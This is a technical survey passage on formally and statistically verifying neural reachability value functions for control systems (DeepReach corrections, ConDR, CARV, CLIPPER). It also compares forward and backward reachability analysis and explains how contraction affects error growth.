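With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 simulations. If more than 0.1% of the remaining states led to failure, a batch of that size would miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻³³.

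With confidence 1 − β, a state drawn uniformly from the corrected safe set is unsafe with probability at most ε. This bounds the unsafe fraction of the set's volume, not the probability of a crash in service. In nine dimensions, a region half as wide as the safe set in every variable holds about 0.2% of its volume. If the vehicle always starts in such a region, half of its starts could be unsafe without violating the bound.

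The correction also applies the same level everywhere, so one badly learned region shrinks the safe set in all the others. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early for a car model with three variables, and the errors were concentrated near one heading. Correcting ten groups of states separately gave a safe set 35% larger than a single correction did. In the nine-variable problem, now with three cooperating cars, a single correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Of a million further samples from the remaining set, five failed, far below the permitted rate of 0.1%.

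Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures in the batch. If k of N simulations fail, the bound holds for any ε that satisfies

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

The same bound also follows from conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to bound the error of a model's predictions. If k of N simulations fail, the safe fraction follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations, this gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

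Tolerating failures can enlarge the safe set considerably. In the nine-variable problem, lowering the assured safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but it also multiplied the permitted unsafe fraction by 26. Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes avoids some of this trade-off. For a rocket landing while avoiding no-go zones, the original network gave no safe set at the 99.99% level, and the retrained network gave one with a volume of 0.19.

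Neither paper covers worst-case disturbances. A simulation with one particular disturbance can reveal a failure but cannot show that every disturbance is harmless.

### Turning a residual bound into a value bound

Solanki and colleagues bound the residual over a whole region instead of at sampled points. They use the equation ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, and they pass the network's formula and its derivatives to dReal, a solver that can handle nonlinear formulas. The solver searches for a point that violates either of these conditions:

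|V_θ(x, 0) − g(x)| ≤ ε₁

|∂V_θ/∂τ − min{0, H(x, ∇V_θ)}| ≤ ε₂

If the solver finds a violation of the bounds, the network is retrained with extra samples nearby. If the solver proves that there is no violation, the bounds hold throughout the region. The solver works with a small numerical tolerance, so a reported violation may be false, but a proof that none exists is valid.

To turn these bounds into a bound on V, let

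W = V_θ − ε₁ − ε₂τ

The subtraction leaves the slopes in the state variables unchanged, so H is the same for W as for V_θ. It lowers the rate of change with τ by ε₂, enough to ensure that ∂W/∂τ ≤ min{0, H(x, ∇W)}. At τ = 0, W is no higher than g. A standard result called the comparison principle then places W on or below V at all later times. Adding the same amounts instead of subtracting them gives the other side:

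V_θ − ε₁ − ε₂τ ≤ V ≤ V_θ + ε₁ + ε₂τ

The states with V_θ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ therefore form an outer approximation of the tube, and those with V_θ ≤ −(ε₁ + ε₂τ) form an inner one. In the wall example, a residual of 1 lasting one second produced an error of almost 1, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible without more information about the residual.

Like the backward sets in earlier sections, this bound relies on trajectories staying inside the checked region.

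The published example is a double integrator with two state variables and a horizon of one second. It computes a forward reachable set, but the method of bounding the error is the same. The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, and the best total error bound, ε₁ + ε₂, was 0.243. The function g is −0.5 at the centre of the initial disc, so this bound is about half of g's magnitude there. Proving the bound took 5,537 seconds. When Solanki and colleagues tried to tighten the bound by another 10%, the solver found a violation that further training could not remove.

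They say the method applies to any continuous-time reachability problem, but acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network. A DeepReach network has 1,536 hidden neurons, about a hundred times as many as the one they certified.

### Training toward the safe side

For safety, only one side of the value bound matters, because a V_θ that is too low merely causes false alarms. A smooth function W never exceeds V if it satisfies two conditions everywhere:

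W ≤ g(x)

∂W/∂τ ≤ H(x, ∇W)

Such a function is a subsolution, and the states where it is at most zero contain the whole true tube.

Givens and colleagues' ConDR trains a network toward a subsolution. Its output has the form

V_θ(x, τ) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(x, τ))

where N is the network and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. The first condition therefore holds whatever the weights are. For the second, the loss penalises every sampled point where ∂V_θ/∂τ − H is above −ε, which leaves a margin for error. Another term rewards the network for keeping one of the two conditions tight. Without this term and the margin, the network labelled every state unsafe.

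Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the equation with the margin lies between V − ετ and V, so its tube contains the true one. They do not prove this for the trained network, which only approximates that solution, but they measured how often its value V_θ was at or below the true value. On the six-variable aircraft problem, this held in 99.4% of states, compared with 47% for DeepReach. The network labelled 0.06% of unsafe states safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach.

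The proof extends to a trained network if the second condition fails by at most δ at every point. Raising the level to δT, where T is the horizon, then restores containment by the same argument as before. For systems with up to 13 variables, Givens and colleagues estimated a δ that holds on 99% of the sampled space with 99.9% confidence. This is not enough for the proof, which requires the bound to hold everywhere. In the wall example, a strip covering only 0.05% of the region can hide a crash.

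In closed-loop tests, ConDR's safety filter led to fewer collisions than DeepReach's but did not eliminate them. In the six-variable problem, runs started from states known to be safe, and another learned network steered the pursuer. Collisions ended 7.8% of runs with ConDR's filter, 9.8% with DeepReach's and 16% with no filter. For the 13-variable quadrotor, the rates were 5.2%, 8.1% and 8.5%, but some of those runs may have started from unsafe states.

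### One network for many obstacle layouts

DeepReach and ConDR need retraining when the obstacles move. Jang and Xiao train a single network for many layouts by giving it only the obstacles near the robot. They cap the safety margin g at 0.2, which leaves the safe set unchanged. Their simulated car moves at 0.6 units per second, so an obstacle more than 0.8 units away cannot bring the margin below the cap within the one-second horizon, and ignoring it introduces no approximation error.

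The network takes up to six nearby discs as input. If there are more, it covers groups of obstacles with larger discs. It computes four candidate values, each with the same structure as ConDR's output, and returns the highest. Taking the highest of several smooth functions can create valleys but not peaks like the one in the wall example. Training maximizes the volume labeled safe, with a penalty wherever the second subsolution condition fails or holds by less than a margin. The program also searches for the local layouts with the worst violations and trains on them again.

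The advantage of Jang and Xiao's loss over a squared two-sided loss is that it lets the network err on the safe side without penalty. They argue instead that the two-sided loss misses dangerous errors because positive and negative residuals cancel, but squared residuals cannot cancel.

In nine car settings with at most six discs nearby, no unsafe state was labelled safe, within the accuracy of the reference grid, and there were no collisions. The network recovered 97% to nearly 100% of the true safe set. In more crowded settings, recovery fell as low as 86%, and one scene had 784 grid points wrongly labelled safe. A runtime check flagged all of them as outside the range of the training data. On a ten-variable quadrotor, at most 0.16% of runs collided, compared with up to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene.

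These results are measurements too. Jang and Xiao state that they claim no formal soundness, and their method assumes that there is no disturbance.

### Verifying the safe set directly

In discrete time, a system that starts in a state with V_θ > 0 stays safe forever if every such state is outside the unsafe set and has a successor with V_θ > 0. V_θ does not have to be close to V for this proof to hold.

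In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train networks until a mixed-integer linear program proves both properties. Each failed proof yields only one counterexample, so they first use gradient search along the boundary of the safe set to find and remove counterexamples in batches.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, Yang and colleagues reward the network for including safe states that enter the set in one step. They also train it to use the same activation patterns for neighbouring states, so the solver has fewer linear pieces to check. Their method produced verified networks for all nine benchmark tasks, but verification can take more than two hours for a fairly small network in a system with four state variables.

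A refined grid can also give formal bounds. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) encloses every possible successor of a grid cell in a box around the successor of the cell's centre, sized by a known limit on how fast the dynamics can separate nearby states. The method computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each cell and splits the cells that remain undecided. It also counts leaving the operating region as a failure, so the proof need not assume that the system stays inside.

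| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Largest system (state variables) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Tomlin (DeepReach) | None | Known dynamics | 10 | 25 hours of training |
| Lin and Bansal | A limited fraction of the safe set is unsafe, with high confidence | No disturbance; starts follow the sampling distribution | 9 | From 75,683 simulations per batch to several million |
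| Solanki and colleagues (CARe) | Value error below a proven limit | Trajectories stay in the checked region | 2 | 1.5 hours for the tightest proof |
| Givens and colleagues (ConDR) | Containment for the exact solution, not for the trained network | Known dynamics and disturbance limits | 13 | 104,000 training rounds |
| Jang and Xiao | None for the trained network | No disturbance; disc or sphere obstacles | 10 | 5.2 hours of training for the car |
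| Yang and colleagues | The system never leaves the verified safe set | Discrete time; an accurate model | At least 4 | Over 2 hours for one proof with 4 variables |
| Tabbara and colleagues (grid) | Proven bounds on the value | Discrete time; known limits on slopes | 5 | Grows exponentially with the number of variables |

Yang and colleagues define their safe set for a given controller, while most of the other methods assume the best possible one. Those methods need the fixed-control Hamiltonian H_π from the last section to check an installed neural controller. Lin and Bansal's correction is the easiest to adapt, since the simulations can run the installed controller. A formal residual bound would require the solver to encode the controller as well as the value network. Even the 40-neuron quadrotor controller from earlier sections is larger than the value network that Solanki and colleagues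 certified.

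## Whether working backward avoids the growth of error

The best published example in favor of working backward involves a small ground robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. When Rober and colleagues checked it in both directions, forward analysis raised a false alarm and backward analysis proved the robot safe. But backward sets also become looser from step to step. BReach-LP's last box for the double integrator had about 25 times the area it needed. Something other than an absence of error in the backward direction must therefore explain the robot result.

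### A robot with two routes

The robot's state is its position, and a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons chooses its horizontal and vertical velocity. Each step lasts one second and adds the velocity to the position. The obstacle is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Rober and colleagues trained the network to imitate a formula that steers the robot around the obstacle and on to the right.

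In the easy scenario, the robot starts within half a unit of (−5, 1) in each coordinate. It passes above the obstacle from every start, and forward boxes are enough to prove safety. In the hard scenario, the starting square is centred on (−5, 0), so the robot passes above the obstacle from the upper starts and below it from the lower ones. Each forward box has to contain both groups of paths, so it also covers the space between them, where the obstacle is. The forward computation took 0.5 seconds and could not prove safety.

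With 12 guided pieces, HyBReach-LP took 2.0 seconds on the hard scenario. Its backward boxes stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting square, so the robot is safe. In their conference paper, Rober and colleagues had used BReach-LP with a 4 by 4 grid to certify nine steps of this scenario in 2.35 seconds.

They also checked that the method can flag a bad controller. They retrained the network to steer the robot towards the obstacle from states along one diagonal line. The robot then hit the obstacle after six seconds, and the fifth and sixth backward boxes overlapped the starting square.

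### Why one convex set cannot work

Tighter forward boxes would not have helped in the hard scenario. A ReLU network is continuous and the starting square is in one piece, so the true forward set stays in one piece at every step. Some starting points lead above the obstacle and others lead below it, so some points between them must do neither. On the horizontal axis, the training formula gives a horizontal velocity of 1 + 2/p at position p, which is zero at p = −2. A robot that starts on the axis therefore slows as it approaches (−2, 0), one unit short of the obstacle.

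If the network follows the formula closely, the true forward set becomes a horseshoe around the front of the obstacle. The horseshoe misses the obstacle, but any convex set containing the horseshoe overlaps the obstacle.

A nonconvex forward set, such as the hybrid zonotopes that Zhang and Xu compute, could follow the horseshoe. With exact sets, working forward or backward would give the same answer. Working backward helped here because the dangerous states lie close together around the obstacle, where a box fits them well.

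Another option is to cut the starting square into pieces. Rober and colleagues argue that this would require a cut that exactly follows the boundary the network has learned between the two routes. The 4 by 4 grid they used for forward analysis in the conference paper has a cut exactly on the axis, where the formula switches sides. But the network only approximates the formula, and if its boundary is slightly off the axis, some pieces still contain starting points for both routes.

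The cut does not have to be perfect, however. Suppose the computed box around a piece grows at most fourfold per step. Over nine steps it grows by a factor of at most 4⁹, or 2¹⁸, so a piece that has been halved 18 times in each coordinate still ends less than one unit wide and can stay in front of the obstacle without touching it. A program that halves only the pieces that fail would need far fewer pieces than a uniform grid. It might still need many, because small pieces have to cover the whole boundary, which is a line across the starting square.

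### Forward methods that split or refine

Cutting the set later in the horizon can take fewer cuts, because the dynamics have already pulled the two groups apart. If distances grow fourfold per step, two states one unit apart at step 5 started about a thousandth of a unit apart. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a forward algorithm, CLIPPER, that can divide the set at an intermediate step into cells, recompute the later sets from each cell, and check every cell separately. With a budget of 96 cells, its final sets on two benchmarks were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than when it cut only the initial set.

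CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold in a 2025 competition benchmark. Proving one of these, for a unicycle over 50 steps, took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for an earlier tool with the same kind of enclosure. The benchmark does not include the two-route robot, so these results don't show how many cuts it would need.

Refinement can also work without any cuts. In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) observe that a loose forward set is good enough if it stays clear of the obstacles. Their algorithm, CARV, computes one concrete box after another until a box touches an obstacle. It then recomputes that box symbolically from an earlier one, limiting how many steps each symbolic computation may cover.

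CARV was tested on a robot that has to avoid two round obstacles for 52 steps. The robot has three state variables, two for position and one for heading.

| Forward method | Time (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set cut into 648 pieces | 540 | proved safe, using all 32 GB of memory |
| Symbolic at every step | 390 for the first 40 steps | ran out of memory |
| Symbolic at every tenth step | 9.7 | false alarm |
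| CARV | 9.3 | proved safe |

CARV found no conflict until step 35, so it needed no symbolic computation before then. The fixed schedule in the third row can also prove safety, but of the intervals from 6 to 24 steps that Rober and How tried, only the 8-step interval worked. CARV succeeded with every limit from 8 up.

These results show that a forward check can control the growth of error over a long horizon by using the obstacles' positions. But CARV alone would not certify the two-route robot, because its refined sets are still single boxes. Rober and How note that a similar approach could work backward.

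Boxes also remain a source of error in CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues report that CORA, a forward tool that uses zonotopes, took only 13 seconds on the unicycle. They think this is because the set rotates as the vehicle turns, which loosens CLIPPER's boxes. Working backward would not help, because the set would still rotate.

### Routes that merge

A single convex set can also approximate poorly in the backward direction if the controller brings distant states together. This happens with the steep cart, where π(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1). If only the stretch from 0.7 to 0.8 is damaged, the cart reaches it in one step from three intervals, [−0.3, −0.2], [0.2, 0.3] and [1.7, 1.8]. The smallest interval containing all three is [−0.3, 1.8], most of which lies outside them.

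If the cart starts between 1 and 1.1, it lies in this interval and the backward check raises an alarm. The forward sets are [0, 0.1], then [0.9, 1], and they keep alternating. Neither touches the damaged stretch, so the forward check proves the cart safe for every horizon. Merging routes cause the same problem for backward analysis as diverging routes do for forward analysis.

### How contraction affects backward error

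Mitchell studied how a small error in a state affects the rest of its trajectory. Let S(t) be the matrix of derivatives of the state at time t with respect to the starting state. For a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), this matrix satisfies the sensitivity equation

dS/dt = F(x(t))·S, with S(0) = I

where F contains the derivatives of f with respect to the state variables, and I is the identity matrix. A small error δ in the starting state becomes an error of about S(t)·δ at time t. It therefore grows by at most a factor of ‖S(t)‖, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

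Errors tend to grow when the eigenvalues of F have large positive real parts and shrink when they have large negative ones. Reversing time replaces F with −F, so if nearby trajectories approach each other going forward, they separate going backward. For dx/dt = −x, over five seconds, an error shrinks to 0.7% of its original size going forward and grows 148-fold going backward.

The same reasoning applies to a neural feedback loop in discrete time, where

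S(t+1) = J(x(t))·S(t)

and J contains the derivatives of the closed loop. Within one linear piece of a ReLU controller with a linear plant, J is the constant matrix A + BC. One step back multiplies an error by the inverse of J, which is large in the directions where J contracts.

If J has no inverse, even a tiny error can add a large region to the backward set. For example, the controller π(x) = −x, clipped to the control limits, moves the cart from every position between −1 and 1 to 0. If the unsafe set is [0.01, 0.5], its exact one-step backward set is [1.01, 1.5]. Enlarging the unsafe set by 0.01 at each end makes it include position 0, so the backward set becomes [−1, 1.51].

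Mitchell's example of extreme contraction is a toggle circuit, whose output has twice the period of its input. Earlier work had used forward reachability to verify that the circuit behaves correctly. But Mitchell computed the eigenvalues of F along a simulated trajectory and found that a backward error could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, over the simulated period. A computer that stores 16 digits would lose all accuracy long before the end of that period.

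The sensitivity is a property of the backward set, so a different algorithm would not remove it. Running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed equation leads to the same growth in error. Mitchell expects comparable growth to be rare in forward analysis, except in chaotic systems, because engineers seldom build deterministic models of inherently unpredictable systems.

### Error and clearance

An error causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the clearance, which is the gap between the exact set and the set it must not intersect. When a system contracts, this gap also grows going backward. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

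Take a plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = a·x(t), and suppose that the program's enclosure adds a slack of d to each end of the set at every step. If the error at one end is e, a forward step changes it to a·e + d and a backward step changes it to e/a + d. For a = 0.5, the errors after ten steps are

forward: d(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 2d

backward: d(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,023d

Suppose the gap between the exact forward set and the unsafe set is g at step 10. Each backward step doubles every distance, so the gap between the exact backward set and the initial set is 1,024g. The forward check succeeds if 2d is less than g, and the backward check succeeds if 1,023d is less than 1,024g. The table compares this plant with one that expands, using g for the smaller of the two gaps in each case.

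| | a = 0.5 (contracting) | a = 2 (expanding) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward error after ten steps | 2d | 1,023d |
| Backward error after ten steps | 1,023d | 2d |
| Largest slack at which the forward check succeeds | about 0.5g | about g |
| Largest slack at which the backward check succeeds | about g | about 0.5g |

The direction with the larger error tolerates twice as much slack, because it adds slack when distances are larger. For a contracting plant, the advantage is a factor of 1/a, or only 11% when a = 0.9. Constant slack therefore favours neither direction much, even when one error is 500 times the other.

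Contraction can shorten a backward check. Suppose a = 0.5, the operating region is [−10, 10] and the unsafe set is [2, 3]. The exact backward sets are [4, 6] and then [8, 12], which the region limits to [8, 10]. The next would be [16, 20], which lies outside the region, so the third set is empty. With a slack of 0.3 per step, the computed set is also empty at the third step. Three steps are therefore enough to check safety for every horizon, provided the system stays in the region.

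### Slack that grows with the set

In most programs the slack is not constant, because linear bounds on a curve get looser as the region widens. For a smooth curve, the gap between the bounds grows roughly with the square of the width. To include this effect, we can have each step add 0.001 times the square of the new set's width to each end. The table shows the results after ten steps with a = 0.5.

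| Direction | Starting width | Exact final width | Computed final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 0.000977 | 0.000979 |
| Backward | 1 | 1,024 | 437,000 |
| Backward, from a tenth of the unsafe set | 0.1 | 102 | 158 |
| Forward, from a much larger initial set | 1,024 | 1 | 5,600 |
| Forward, from a tenth of that initial set | 102 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

If the initial and unsafe sets are equally wide, this kind of slack causes much more error in the expanding direction. The forward set is only 0.2% too wide, whereas the backward set is 427 times too wide. Most of that excess comes from the last few steps. After five steps, the backward set is 36 wide instead of 32. From then on, slack widens the set, which produces more slack.

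The fourth row shows that contraction does not always keep error from growing in a forward check. When the initial set is 1,024 wide, each step adds so much error that the computed set never shrinks as it should. The width of the sets along the way therefore matters more than the direction, and splitting the starting set into ten pieces fixes both the forward and backward computations.

Set size also affects exact methods. In Zhang and Xu's analysis of recurrent controllers, the number of undecided neurons depends partly on the size of the initial set.

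### Contraction in one direction and expansion in another

Many plants contract in some directions and expand in others. Consider a plant that halves its first state variable and doubles its second at every step:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t)

Suppose the initial set and the unsafe set are both squares one unit wide, and the same quadratic slack is applied to each variable separately. After ten forward steps, the second variable has a computed range of 437,000, while its exact range is 1,024. Taking ten backward steps instead only moves this error to the first variable. The error is much smaller with five forward steps and five backward steps, which produce boxes with no side longer than 36, compared with an exact length of 32.

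The two-route robot has a point like this in front of the obstacle, near (−2, 0). There, the training formula halves small differences along the axis with every step but pushes robots on opposite sides of the axis apart. A long forward computation stretches the set across the axis, while a long backward computation from a target near this point would stretch the set along the axis.

### Conditions that favour each direction

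The robot's obstacle suits backward analysis because the controller steers away from it. On the axis between −2 and the obstacle, for example, the formula sends the robot back to the left. States near the obstacle therefore move apart going forward, so backward sets spread little. When a controller brings the system to rest, states near the resting state move closer together instead, and forward sets shrink. To check that a vehicle avoids a wall and then parks, an engineer may therefore need backward steps near the wall and forward steps near the parking space.

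Working backward also has an advantage when the unsafe set is small, because the computation starts from a narrow set. But an obstacle that looks small on a map can be large in the full state space. In the quadrotor test by Rober and colleagues, the unsafe set is two units wide in each of six state variables, so its volume is 64. The initial set allows each velocity to vary by at most 0.04, and its volume is 0.000002. By size alone, forward analysis had a large advantage, but the backward check needed only one step because the controller steers firmly away from the obstacle.

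A controller like this also removes the need to choose a horizon, because the backward sets stay inside the obstacle or become empty. If a concrete forward set lies inside the previous one, the previous set contains all its own successors, so the system can never leave it. Forward analysis can therefore also cover every horizon, provided that none of the sets computed so far touches the unsafe set. Strongly contracting loops often settle into such a set, so forward analysis suits them even for long horizons.

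Without either shortcut, forward analysis has so far handled long horizons better. Published tests of BReach-LP, its successors and DRiPy go back at most ten steps, while those of the forward methods CARV and CLIPPER cover about 50. Step counts can exaggerate this difference because steps vary in length. The two-route robot's nine one-second steps cover nine seconds, while CARV's 52 steps of 0.2 seconds cover 10.4 seconds. The comparison also depends on the computation per step, which Akinwande and colleagues expect to be greater for backward analysis.

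An engineer can estimate contraction before choosing whether to work forward or backward, for instance by simulating pairs of nearby states and measuring whether they approach each other or separate. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses an estimated contraction rate to decide when and where a forward program should split its sets, and reports much more accurate sets in a fraction of the running time of earlier methods. A similar estimate along trajectories near the unsafe set could help decide how many steps to take backward.
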